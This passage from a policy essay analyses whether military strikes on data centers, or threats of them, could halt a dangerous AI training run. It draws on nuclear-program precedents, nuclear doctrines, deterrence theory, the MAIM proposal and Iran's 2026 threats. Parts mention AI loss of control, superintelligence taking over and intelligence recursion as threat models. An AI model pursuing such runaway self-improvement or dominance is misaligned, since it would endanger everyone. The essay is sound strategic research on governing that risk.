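The builder also has ways to shorten the delay. It could simply accept a slower run. Work planned for 100 days would take 500 days on one-fifth of the chips, which is a delay of about thirteen months without any new methods. If the run had already reached day 80 and a recent copy was safe elsewhere, the remaining 20 days of work would take 100, and the strike would cost less than three months. (This assumes that the surviving chips can still work together on one model.)

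Even a modest supply of new chips would speed the builder's recovery. If it doubled its surviving compute every year while methods improved threefold, the combined gain would be sixfold a year, and it would recover in 0.9 years instead of 1.5. Cutting off the builder's suppliers may therefore matter as much as the bombing.

### What attacks on nuclear programs add

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared attacks on nuclear facilities. Their cases include Allied raids on heavy water production in occupied Norway during the Second World War, raids in the Iran-Iraq War, and Israel's attack on Osirak. In their account, an attack can slow a program by destroying a facility it can't do without or by making foreign suppliers less willing to help. They found that attacks had sometimes delayed programs, but under conditions that a future attacker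 could not count on.

The sample is small, and Iraq was the target more than once. Several of the attacks took place during larger wars, so it is hard to separate the effects of the bombing from those of occupation, defeat or sanctions. Even so, the two mechanisms apply fairly well to AI.

Chips are the hardest thing for an AI project to do without, and they come from fewer suppliers than most parts of a nuclear program. If a strike persuaded chipmakers and cloud companies to stop dealing with the builder, it could still be short of computing power after repairing the damage. But a strike that most governments considered illegal might instead increase the builder's supply, if a friendly power responded by sending some of its own chips.

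Estimates of how far bombing set an AI project back would depend on what counted as recovery, as they did for Iran's nuclear program. The project might restart a small training run within weeks even if rebuilding the whole cluster took two years.

### Years or months?

A strike would be most likely to set a project back by years if it destroyed nearly all of the builder's installed chips at once, before the training run had produced a dangerous model, and if the builder could not make, buy, smuggle or rent replacements. A poor or isolated state with one large cluster might fit this description. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, could both start replacing their losses at once, because American companies design the most advanced chips and China makes AI chips of its own.

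The delay would more likely last months if many chips survived or had not yet arrived, if the builder had spare capacity elsewhere, or if an ally would lend it some. It would be shorter still if training had finished and a copy of the weights existed outside the building. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so the fifth of the chips that survived might be enough to run it.

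A delay of a few months could still be useful to a coalition that had planned how to use it. The coalition could cut off chip supplies, get inspectors into the builder's remaining data centers, or finish negotiating a treaty that others had been slow to sign. Safety researchers would also have more time, although even a year would not be much if Yudkowsky is right that they may need thirty years.

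A government that fears a rival cares most about the gap between their two projects, and a year's delay could end the rival's lead. Someone who fears extinction from AI also needs to know which other projects are still training. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes on Yandex to have a minimal effect on the global AI race, since by one estimate Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Even a strike on the leading project would delay a dangerous system only until the next fastest project built one, unless that project had stopped too.

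## What would a strike on a nuclear-armed state risk?

Bombing a data center in the United States or China would risk a war between nuclear powers, and nobody can predict with much confidence whether that war would turn nuclear. American leaders considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programs in their early years, and Soviet leaders at least hinted at attacking China's, but none of them did. Since then, nuclear-armed states have absorbed many conventional attacks on their own territory, including Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers in October 2026, without using nuclear weapons. But none of those attacks hit a project that the target's leaders thought would decide their country's future.

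### The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had atomic bombs, and some people wanted it to act against the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought Washington should threaten war to make the Soviets accept international control of atomic energy, which is close to what supporters of an enforced AI treaty propose. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, summarizes the reasoning of Russell, Winston Churchill and others: if the democracies should have fought Hitler early, they should also fight Stalin before he had atomic bombs.

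The idea was widespread among American military planners too, although they rarely stated it openly. Gentile explains in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that it clashed with a powerful American ideal of never striking first, so its advocates were often cryptic. Those who spoke plainly got into trouble. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned him. Days later, the air force suspended the head of its war college for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

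NSC-68, the strategy paper that President Truman's advisers completed in April 1950, rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union. It argued that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet leaders surrender and that their army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. A military committee had estimated in 1949 that even destroying seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country. NSC-68 also argued that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant, but it did not rule out striking first if a Soviet attack was about to begin.

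The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars believe, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work. In his account, officials saw the American lead as temporary, which gave them a reason to use it soon. President Eisenhower wondered in a September 1953 memo to his secretary of state whether the country's duty to future generations might require it to start a war at the best moment. The next year he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left the region from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. In August 1954 he told reporters that he would not listen to anyone who seriously proposed preventive war, and his written security policy ruled it out by the start of 1955.

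*Historical Trends on Preemption* calls moral aversion to starting a war probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. This may overstate the role of morality, because the military objections in NSC-68 would have been serious even for a government without moral qualms.

### China, 1961 to 1964

The Kennedy administration got further with planning. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would endanger the American position in Asia, and one of his officials recalled him musing that an anonymous airplane might "take out the Chinese facilities".

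In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to coerce China, including propaganda, a blockade, air raids and a tactical nuclear strike on a selected target. In his covering memo, General Curtis LeMay, who was known as a hawk, called overt military force unrealistic. If the United States acted alone, China might retaliate and the fighting might escalate. The Chiefs thought China might give in quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated with the United States.

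In July 1963 Kennedy therefore had his envoy Averell Harriman try to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would take action against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that a China with nuclear weapons would become "more restrained".

American officials kept looking for other methods. They discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, but Kennedy doubted that planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach Baotou, deep inside China, without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

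In April 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, became the first civilian official to analyze in detail whether a strike on China's nuclear sites was a good idea. He conceded that destroying the sites would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But Washington might not know where all the sites were. A strike would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defenses. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson had already concluded that a nuclear-armed China would remain cautious, because the United States could destroy it and it could not do the same. He did not think the threat was serious enough to justify the risk.

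Johnson thought other countries might accept a strike if China openly flouted worldwide arms control agreements. But he pointed out that China would probably have tested a bomb before anyone could negotiate such agreements. Supporters of an AI treaty face the same timing problem.

On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test go ahead rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open attacking the nuclear sites if fighting with China broke out for some other reason, and acting jointly with Moscow. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador again rebuffed the idea of joint action.

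China exploded its first bomb on October 16, 1964, although American intelligence had predicted in late August that it would not do so before the end of the year. Analysts had assumed that the bomb would use plutonium from a reactor they believed was at Baotou, but it used uranium enriched at Lanzhou, a plant they had described as behind schedule. A raid on the supposed reactor would probably not have stopped the test. An attacker relying on satellite pictures could similarly bomb the wrong data center.

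Burr and Richelson judge that an attack on China's nuclear program would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, although restraint had a downside, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan followed in 1998. The precedent is also less reassuring for people who fear that AI will cause human extinction. Johnson's advisers could let China have the bomb because they expected to deter China from using it. Yudkowsky and others who expect superintelligence to kill everyone deny that anybody could deter it.

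### Moscow's soundings in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union saw China as a greater threat. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. China had tested a hydrogen bomb by then but had few means of delivering one. The American government said publicly that it would be deeply concerned if the conflict grew into a major war.

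Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow intended to attack. The Soviet threat may have helped bring China to border talks that October. It also frightened Chinese leaders into leaving Beijing, and they reportedly put their small nuclear force on alert. Even threatening a nuclear-armed state's most valued program can therefore be dangerous.

The table compares the reasons for holding back. The Soviet entries for 1969 are more speculative, because the documents are thinner.

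| Strike considered | Intelligence | Likely effect | Fear of wider war | Moral or political objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States on the Soviet Union, 1945–1954 | Poor knowledge of Soviet sites | Would not force surrender | Soviet conquest of Europe, later atomic retaliation | Strong |
| United States on China, 1963–1964 | Wrong about the bomb's fuel and timing | Four or five years' delay | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases | Charges of racism and of starting a war |
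| Soviet Union on China, 1969 | Unclear | China might keep some weapons | A long land war, with American hostility | Little sign of one |

### When states attack nuclear programs

These cases suggest that fear of retaliation restrains governments, but the best-known statistical study found evidence against this. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the instances between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. They found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred attackers who felt sufficiently threatened.

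The estimated effect of earlier fighting is statistically strong, at 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the historical judgments about which discussions were serious enough to include.

The United States and China would meet all three conditions, since they fought each other in Korea, so the study gives some reason to expect that an American government would consider striking a Chinese AI project it feared. The study is a poor guide to whether that government would carry out the strike. Its data include plans that leaders considered and then dropped, and fear of retaliation may have its greatest effect when leaders decide whether to go ahead. Most of the attacks that did take place were also on countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive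 War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks on such countries since 1941.

### Four routes to nuclear use

Suppose the United States bombed a large data center in China with conventional weapons. The most obvious danger is that China could retaliate in kind against American data centers or the bases the aircraft came from, and Washington would then have to decide how to respond. The first attack might also be much bigger than a single airstrike, because reaching a target deep inside China could mean destroying radars and air defenses on the way. Each round would bring the fighting closer to forces that both sides need for nuclear deterrence.

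A strike could also escalate through a mistaken warning. Radar operators can detect incoming bombers or missiles but not their targets, and some types can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. In 1964, Robert Johnson warned that Beijing or Moscow could mistake a limited raid deep inside China for the start of a major attack. The problem is worse today because Gansu and Inner Mongolia, two of the regions where China is concentrating its computing, also contain fields of missile silos. The silos can be hundreds of miles from the data centers, but officers would have only minutes to work out which of them was the target.

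The attacker could reduce this danger by announcing the target as the missiles took off. The United States warned Russian forces before it struck a Syrian air base in 2017, but those Russians were not the target. China's leaders would have to believe an enemy that was already bombing them, and an earlier warning would help their air defenses.

The third route is damage to systems that also serve nuclear command. Nuclear forces need communications, electricity and satellites, and often share them with conventional forces. An attacker that cut the power to a computing campus, or planted malicious code in its network, might disable an early-warning data link it did not know existed. China's leaders would see part of their nuclear command failing during an attack, and might think that disabling it was the attacker's real aim.

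The fourth risk is that Chinese leaders might think the raid was the first step in a campaign to disarm them and use their nuclear weapons before they lost the chance. This could also happen without any raid. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its deterrent. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that this belief could be enough even if the rival's AI could not do this.

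### What the nuclear powers say they would do

The Federation of American Scientists' *Planning for the Unthinkable* (2025) observes that China's buildup, Russia's nuclear threats and NATO's response have revived debate about how nuclear states intend to use their weapons. None of the three largest nuclear powers has said it would respond to the loss of a data center with a nuclear strike, but their published policies differ in how far they allow for one.

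China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Taken literally, the promise excludes a nuclear reply to any conventional or cyber attack. But Chinese strategists have debated whether the promise would still hold after a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces. A 2004 textbook for the country's missile troops also discussed signaling a lower nuclear threshold if an enemy threatened conventional strikes on major targets such as hydroelectric dams. The textbook is old and was not a statement of government policy, but it shows that some Chinese officers have thought about using nuclear threats to protect infrastructure.

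Russia's doctrine, revised in November 2024, is more permissive. It allows nuclear use in response to conventional aggression that critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. It also allows nuclear use in response to attacks on important state or military facilities that would disrupt a nuclear response, or to reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones have been launched and are crossing the border. It treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. An attack on an ordinary commercial data center would not obviously meet these conditions, but a large raid might, because of the number of aircraft or drones involved.

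The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review included attacks on civilian infrastructure among the non-nuclear attacks that might bring a nuclear response. The 2022 review referred less specifically to a narrow range of high-consequence strategic attacks. Destroying one training cluster would probably fall outside that range, but simultaneous strikes on most of the country's large data centers might fall within it, because so many hospitals, banks and government offices depend on them.

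Governments write these documents partly to frighten their enemies, so the documents may overstate how readily a leader would act. The decision also rests with a few people under extreme pressure, who could ignore the text and either act when its conditions aren't met or hold back when they are.

### The strikes on Russia

Russia's restraint since 2024 suggests that it does not automatically use nuclear weapons when its written conditions for doing so are met. Ukraine sent drones far into Russian territory in its October raids on data centers, and it has had Western support throughout the war. Moscow could have argued that its doctrine applied, but it did not use nuclear weapons.

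Two earlier attacks are better evidence of restraint, because they hit Russia's nuclear forces directly and Russia did not respond to either with nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a radar station in Russia's missile warning system. In June 2025 drones launched from trucks inside Russia destroyed several long-range bombers of a type built to carry nuclear weapons.

Other nuclear-armed states have shown similar restraint. India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases in May 2025 and agreed to a ceasefire after four days, and Iran has repeatedly fired missiles at Israel. The record is fairly encouraging for anyone who thinks that leaders will not start a nuclear war over a conventional raid. (It is also a record of the cases that ended well. If one had not, few people would be citing the others.)

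The October strikes are an imperfect analogy for an American attack on a Chinese AI project. They came in the fifth year of a war in which Ukraine had gradually hit increasingly valuable targets, so no single raid was a great shock. Russia was already bombing Ukrainian cities and had plenty of conventional ways to retaliate. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Moscow had no reason to fear that Kyiv would follow up with a disarming strike. None of these conditions would apply to a surprise American raid in peacetime.

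The targets also mattered less to Russia. It was already well behind the leading AI powers, so the raids did not take away a lead that it thought would determine its place in the world.

### Would an attack on a decisive project be different?

The case for expecting restraint is that a Chinese leader who used nuclear weapons over the loss of a replaceable data center would risk the destruction of the rest of the country.

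James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the RAND collection, gives another reason to think a state could survive losing the AI race. He doubts that AGI would let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a perfect defense against them. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off networks. So even a state with far better AI and a much larger economy could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

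If leaders agreed with Fearon, they could treat a raid on a data center as a serious but limited loss, but they would also have much less reason to bomb a rival's data center. Supporters of strikes who fear a rival's power tend to believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. They cannot easily assume that a rival who shares this belief would accept the destruction of its project calmly.

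Those who fear an accident could hope that the target's leaders would secretly be relieved by a strike, or would at least understand that the attackers were not trying to conquer them. This is possible if the builder has a runaway system it cannot stop, but unlikely if it thinks its model is safe, as it presumably does if it is still training it. In that case, the government would see the strike as an unprovoked attack on its most important industry.

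Timing probably matters as well. A government would have less to lose from a strike on an early, unremarkable cluster than from one on a project it thought was weeks from success. In the CNAS report, Stokes divides the race into phases by how close each country is to AGI, but warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe AGI's arrival. Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the statistical study on nuclear programs, thinks a long period of such uncertainty would make miscalculation more likely. A strike meant to come early might therefore hit a project whose owners believed they had almost finished.

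*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war as high both in a world where states restrain each other with threats of sabotage and in one where the United States races for control of AI. It rates the risk as low under an internationally agreed halt, which seems reasonable while the major powers cooperate. If one of them refused and the others bombed it to enforce the halt, the danger would be much closer to that of the sabotage scenario.

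The risk would also accumulate if the coalition had to strike again each time the builder recovered. If, for illustration, each strike independently carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear war, ten strikes would carry a chance of about 18 percent. The chance per strike could fall if the target grew used to the raids, as Russia seems to have done, or rise if the target promised its public after each one that the next would bring a harsher response.

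## Would a threat to strike data centers be believed?

The worse the war that might follow a strike on data centers, the less believable the threat. If a coalition ordered the United States or China to halt a training run, the country's leaders could reasonably suspect a bluff, because a strike would endanger the coalition too. A weaker state would have more reason to believe the threat, but it might hide or protect its data centers instead of giving up the project.

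### What the target has to believe

A threat is credible if its target expects the government making it to carry it out. That government needs the means to hit the project and a way to detect a violation. It must also have a reason to strike once a violation occurs, since a government may sincerely intend to fight and later decide it would rather not.

The builder must also expect to be safe if it complies. The American economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "one more step and I shoot" deters only if it implies "and if you stop I won't". The usual cautionary example is Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear program in 2003 and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him in 2011. North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

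### A worked example

Suppose a developer gains 10 if it finishes a model without being attacked, loses 40 if it is attacked, and gets nothing if it stops. If it thinks the chance of a strike is *p*, the expected value of going ahead is 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 10 − 50*p*. The threat deters the developer only if this value is negative, which requires *p* to be above 20 percent.

That is hard to achieve because several things have to go right for the coalition. Suppose the developer thinks the coalition has a 60 percent chance of noticing the training run, a 50 percent chance of then daring to strike, and a 60 percent chance of hitting what matters. The overall chance of a successful strike is then 18 percent, so the developer goes ahead.

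The 20 percent threshold also assumes that stopping is free and safe. The table shows how it rises if the developer expects something worse.

| What the developer expects if it stops | Chance of a strike needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| No loss and no strike | Above 20 percent |
| A loss of 10, because a competitor overtakes it | Above 40 percent |
| A one-in-four chance of a strike anyway | Above 40 percent |
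| A loss of 40, as bad as a strike | No threat is enough |

The coalition also has to compare striking with yielding. Suppose it loses 30 if the project finishes, it loses 20 through retaliation and lost trade if it strikes, and a strike stops the project with probability *q*. Yielding leaves the coalition at −30 and striking leaves it at −20 − 30(1 − *q*), so it prefers to strike only if *q* is above two-thirds. If it would lose 50 through retaliation, yielding would be better even if the strike were certain to work. A developer that can work this out will put *p* close to zero, however fierce the warnings.

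Someone who expects the finished model to kill everyone would rate the harm from yielding far above 30 and would strike at much worse odds. But the developer has to believe the coalition really expects this. If the developer thinks the talk of extinction is a cover for commercial rivalry, it will use the lower number.

### Making a doubtful threat believable

Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threatener can gain by giving up its freedom to back down, like an army that burns the bridge behind it. Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty permits parties to take protective actions but does not require them to, so a builder could still hope that nobody would. An obligation to act would be a stronger commitment, but governments have good reason not to give up a decision about war.

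Schelling also saw that a state can credibly threaten to risk a disaster even when it could not credibly threaten to cause one deliberately. Few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a training run, but people might believe a threat to take a smaller step, such as an open cyberattack, that could escalate out of control. The threat works because of that danger, so no state can use this method safely.

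James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, distinguished two kinds of costly signal in a 1997 article. Leaders tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them if they later back down, such as promising voters that they will act. They sink costs when they spend money up front that they cannot recover, such as by moving bombers to a distant base. In the example above, suppose leaders would lose an additional 25 at home if they yielded after a public warning. Yielding would then lose them 55 in total, more than the 50 they would lose from retaliation, so they would launch a strike that was certain to work. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this also makes war more likely if the other side does not give in.

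The most informative sunk cost for an AI coalition would probably be halting its own large training runs. This would show that its fear was real. It would also make its promise to leave compliant builders alone more believable, since the coalition would not be using their pause to get ahead.

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how leaders judged their opponents in the European crises of the 1930s, the disputes over Berlin from 1958 to 1961, and the Cuban missile crisis. He found that they looked mainly at the opponent's military power and the interests at stake, and paid little attention to its record of carrying out threats. His findings challenge the common belief that a state must carry out its threats to be believed next time. Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials kept taking his threats seriously as Soviet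 power grew.

However, a 2015 statistical study by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that states that had backed down faced more challenges afterwards. The two results are compatible if a state's record matters somewhat but its power matters more. In that case, bombing a cluster in a poor country first would do little to convince China of a coalition's threat. Chinese leaders would already know that the coalition could do that, but they would still doubt whether it would dare to attack China.

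### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The fullest attempt to build a policy on such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state racing toward superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it keeps control of the system, it may be able to dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the system may threaten everyone's survival. Rivals will therefore try to disable the project before either happens, and they can, because advanced AI depends on a few huge and poorly guarded sites. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from trying to get ahead alone.

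The escalation ladder runs from espionage to strikes on data centers, and in the worst case states might also threaten each other's assets outside AI. Governments would agree on the ladder in advance, put data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what goes on inside to avoid attacking by mistake.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) treats an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved, as the main red line. It describes this as the most plausible route to a decisive lead, because a country a few months ahead could suddenly pull much further ahead. It also says that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

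MAIM's name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Under MAD, however, a state holds its weapons back unless it is attacked, while under MAIM it acts first, against a project that has not yet harmed it. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first, and objects that MAIM inverts this. Hendrycks and Khoja concede the difference but think it is unhelpful to judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, and they compare it instead to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program. That campaign led to a second war and left the uranium unaccounted for.

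### Where is the line?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no equally clear event, so a developer can advance in steps that are each too small to justify a war. The move to fully automated research seems to pose the same problem. A company may automate 10% of its research one year and 50% the next, while keeping a few people to approve the results. Its rivals would have to decide which step justified a strike.

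Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. The point is fair as far as it goes. But a government that shuts down a foreign power grid knows that it has done something extreme, whereas a laboratory that automates a little more of its work may honestly think it has crossed nothing. (It is also hard to know how many attacks on the grid anyone had wanted to make.)

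They add that when warnings fail, the developer will learn from the first acts of sabotage that it has gone too far, though it may not notice covert sabotage.

A recursion might also happen too fast for anyone to respond. David Abecassis, one of MIRI's treaty drafters, has argued that it might take only days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, the red line would have to come earlier, when the evidence of danger was weaker. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* tests the proposal against the standard conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line, and finds that in its present form it does not meet them. MIRI makes this criticism even though it takes the danger of superintelligence seriously and has itself proposed military strikes as a last resort.

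### Hidden progress and too many targets

According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a rival that cannot see the other side's AI work well can miss an advance that gives that side dominance, or mistake normal work for a threat. Wildeford and Delaney expect both mistakes to become more likely if developers learn to spread training over many sites or put data centers underground.

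Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. Governments would certainly worry about each other's projects anyway. But a government that has publicly promised to act on its suspicions will find it harder to wait for better evidence, so the promise can turn a false alarm into an attack.

The country making the threat may also be unable to carry it out. In an earlier critique, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to any plan to cripple a whole country's AI industry. It is a weaker objection to interrupting one training run, which might require hitting only a few data center campuses, although a large country could then move the work to others.

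Even a feasible strike might be too dangerous to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a rival can deter a strike by threatening to retaliate, and that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. This matches the case in the worked example where retaliation is set at 50. They suggest that the United States could deliberately exploit this fear of nuclear war by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centers and hiding its progress, though they call this strategy risky.

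### Would the threat slow anyone down?

Rehman and colleagues also doubted that a believable threat would change much. They wrote that a state loses its AI program whether it halts the program or has it bombed, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid a strike. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table. The argument probably overstates the problem, because a developer that stops can still use its chips to sell ordinary services. If stopping meant a loss of 20, half the loss from a strike, a 60 percent chance of a strike would be enough to deter it, though that is still a high probability for a threat with so many doubtful parts.

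Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even against a determined builder, because the builder would have to spend money protecting itself, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But the threat might also speed the project up because, as the RAND critics observed, a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack.

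Another objection is that MAIM is itself aggression. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defense with attack, because the coercion comes from the state that seeks total dominance. They expect norms to change once governments understand the stakes. They may be right, but for now training a model is normal business, unlike bombing a data center, which also raises legal difficulties. A government that receives such a threat is therefore likely to see itself as the victim, which gives it a political reason to refuse.

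Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development. They would keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and protect themselves by dispersing, hiding and defending their data centers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict over AI. Both proposals contradict MAIM, which needs projects to remain visible and vulnerable.

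Their disagreement depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with progress much faster in some fields than in others, so no single moment would justify a war. If Mazarr is right, MAIM is dangerous and mostly unnecessary. But if a recursion could produce an overwhelming lead within months, protecting one's own data centers would do little about the rival's lead, and a promise of restraint would be hard to keep.

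### Obama's red line

President Barack Obama said in August 2012 that the movement or use of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line and change his calculus. The following June, his government concluded that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, and it promised the rebels more help in response. On August 21, 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed more than 1,400 people in the Damascus suburbs, by a US government estimate.

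Obama decided to strike but announced on August 31 that he would first ask Congress, which looked likely to refuse. British members of parliament had voted against taking part two days earlier. In September Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria agreed. International inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 metric tons of declared chemicals. But Syria had not given up everything, and it used sarin again in 2017.

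Many critics think the episode ruined American credibility and encouraged Russia to seize Crimea six months later. If Press is right, that connection is doubtful, because Ukraine mattered far more to Moscow than to Washington whatever had happened in Syria. The threat also achieved more than most bombing campaigns would have. Bashar al-Assad handed over most of his chemical arsenal even though he had good reason to doubt that the Americans would attack.

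Assad could give up his chemical weapons because he did not need them to survive and Russia had offered him a way out that kept him in power. A government would lose much more by stopping its AI project if it thought the project would decide the country's future. Assad's violation was also unusually easy to see, since videos of the victims appeared within hours and UN inspectors collected samples. Even so, the smaller attacks earlier that year had shown that an opponent could cross the line gradually, as Wildeford and Delaney expect an AI developer to do.

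### Iran's threats in the Gulf

Unlike Obama, Iran backed its threats against technology companies in 2026 with a recent demonstration. Its drones had hit Amazon's data centers on March 1. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* reports that on March 11 the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, said they would attack 29 offices and data centers of companies including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. On March 31 they threatened 18 firms, with attacks to begin the next day. Truthdig later wrote that Iran had not followed through and might have been bluffing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Threatens to Bomb $30B Stargate AI Datacenter in the UAE* mentions an alleged strike on Amazon in Bahrain after the second threat, so Iran may have carried out a small part of that threat.

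On April 3 Iran released a video about Stargate UAE, the $30 billion first phase of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and other American companies are helping to build. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), an Iranian spokesman said Iran would strike if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. The Next Web (2026) called the threat conditional, not imminent. In Schelling's terms it was better designed than the March threats, because Iran named an act that everyone would see and implied that it would not strike otherwise. The video also showed satellite pictures of a site whose location was not public. Iran does not appear to have struck it.

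The United Arab Emirates took the danger seriously. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites six anonymous sources in reporting that the country was quietly revising its five-gigawatt project. Four of them said the single ten-square-mile campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering interceptors, jamming equipment and underground halls, and storing the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase would continue with extra protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned, and The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* also found that construction had continued.

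This is some of the best evidence of how a builder responds to a believable threat, and it should worry supporters of enforcement. The Emirates kept the project and planned to put it where bombs would do less damage. The case is not a clean test, because Iran was trying to influence Washington and never offered to spare the Emirates if they stopped building. The review also began soon after Iran's first attacks on the Gulf, so the missiles probably mattered more than the videos.

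It also counts against one of Hendrycks and Khoja's arguments. If a rival hardened its data centers and refused to negotiate, they would treat the hardening as confirmation of belligerent intentions. But the Emirates had an ordinary reason to harden theirs. As more states bomb data centers in ordinary wars, concrete and interceptors will be weaker evidence that a builder is planning a bid for superintelligence.

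Iran's security chief renewed the threat in October, warning that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. Cloud companies cannot honestly promise customers that their data centers would not be targeted. Such a threat can therefore raise insurance costs and drive away business without another strike, and a coalition might slow a commercial AI project the same way. A government that pays for its own cluster would care much less about insurance costs or lost customers.

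### Which red lines could an outsider see?

| Possible red line | What an outsider could see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A very large data center | Construction, power lines and cooling | The purpose is unclear |
| A training run above a compute cap | Little without inspectors or spies | Small clusters can exceed a low cap |
| AI research without people | Almost nothing from outside | The change may be gradual |
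| A model with a dangerous ability | Test results, if the developer shares them | The model already exists |
| Refusal to admit inspectors | The refusal itself | Requires a treaty, and may have other causes |

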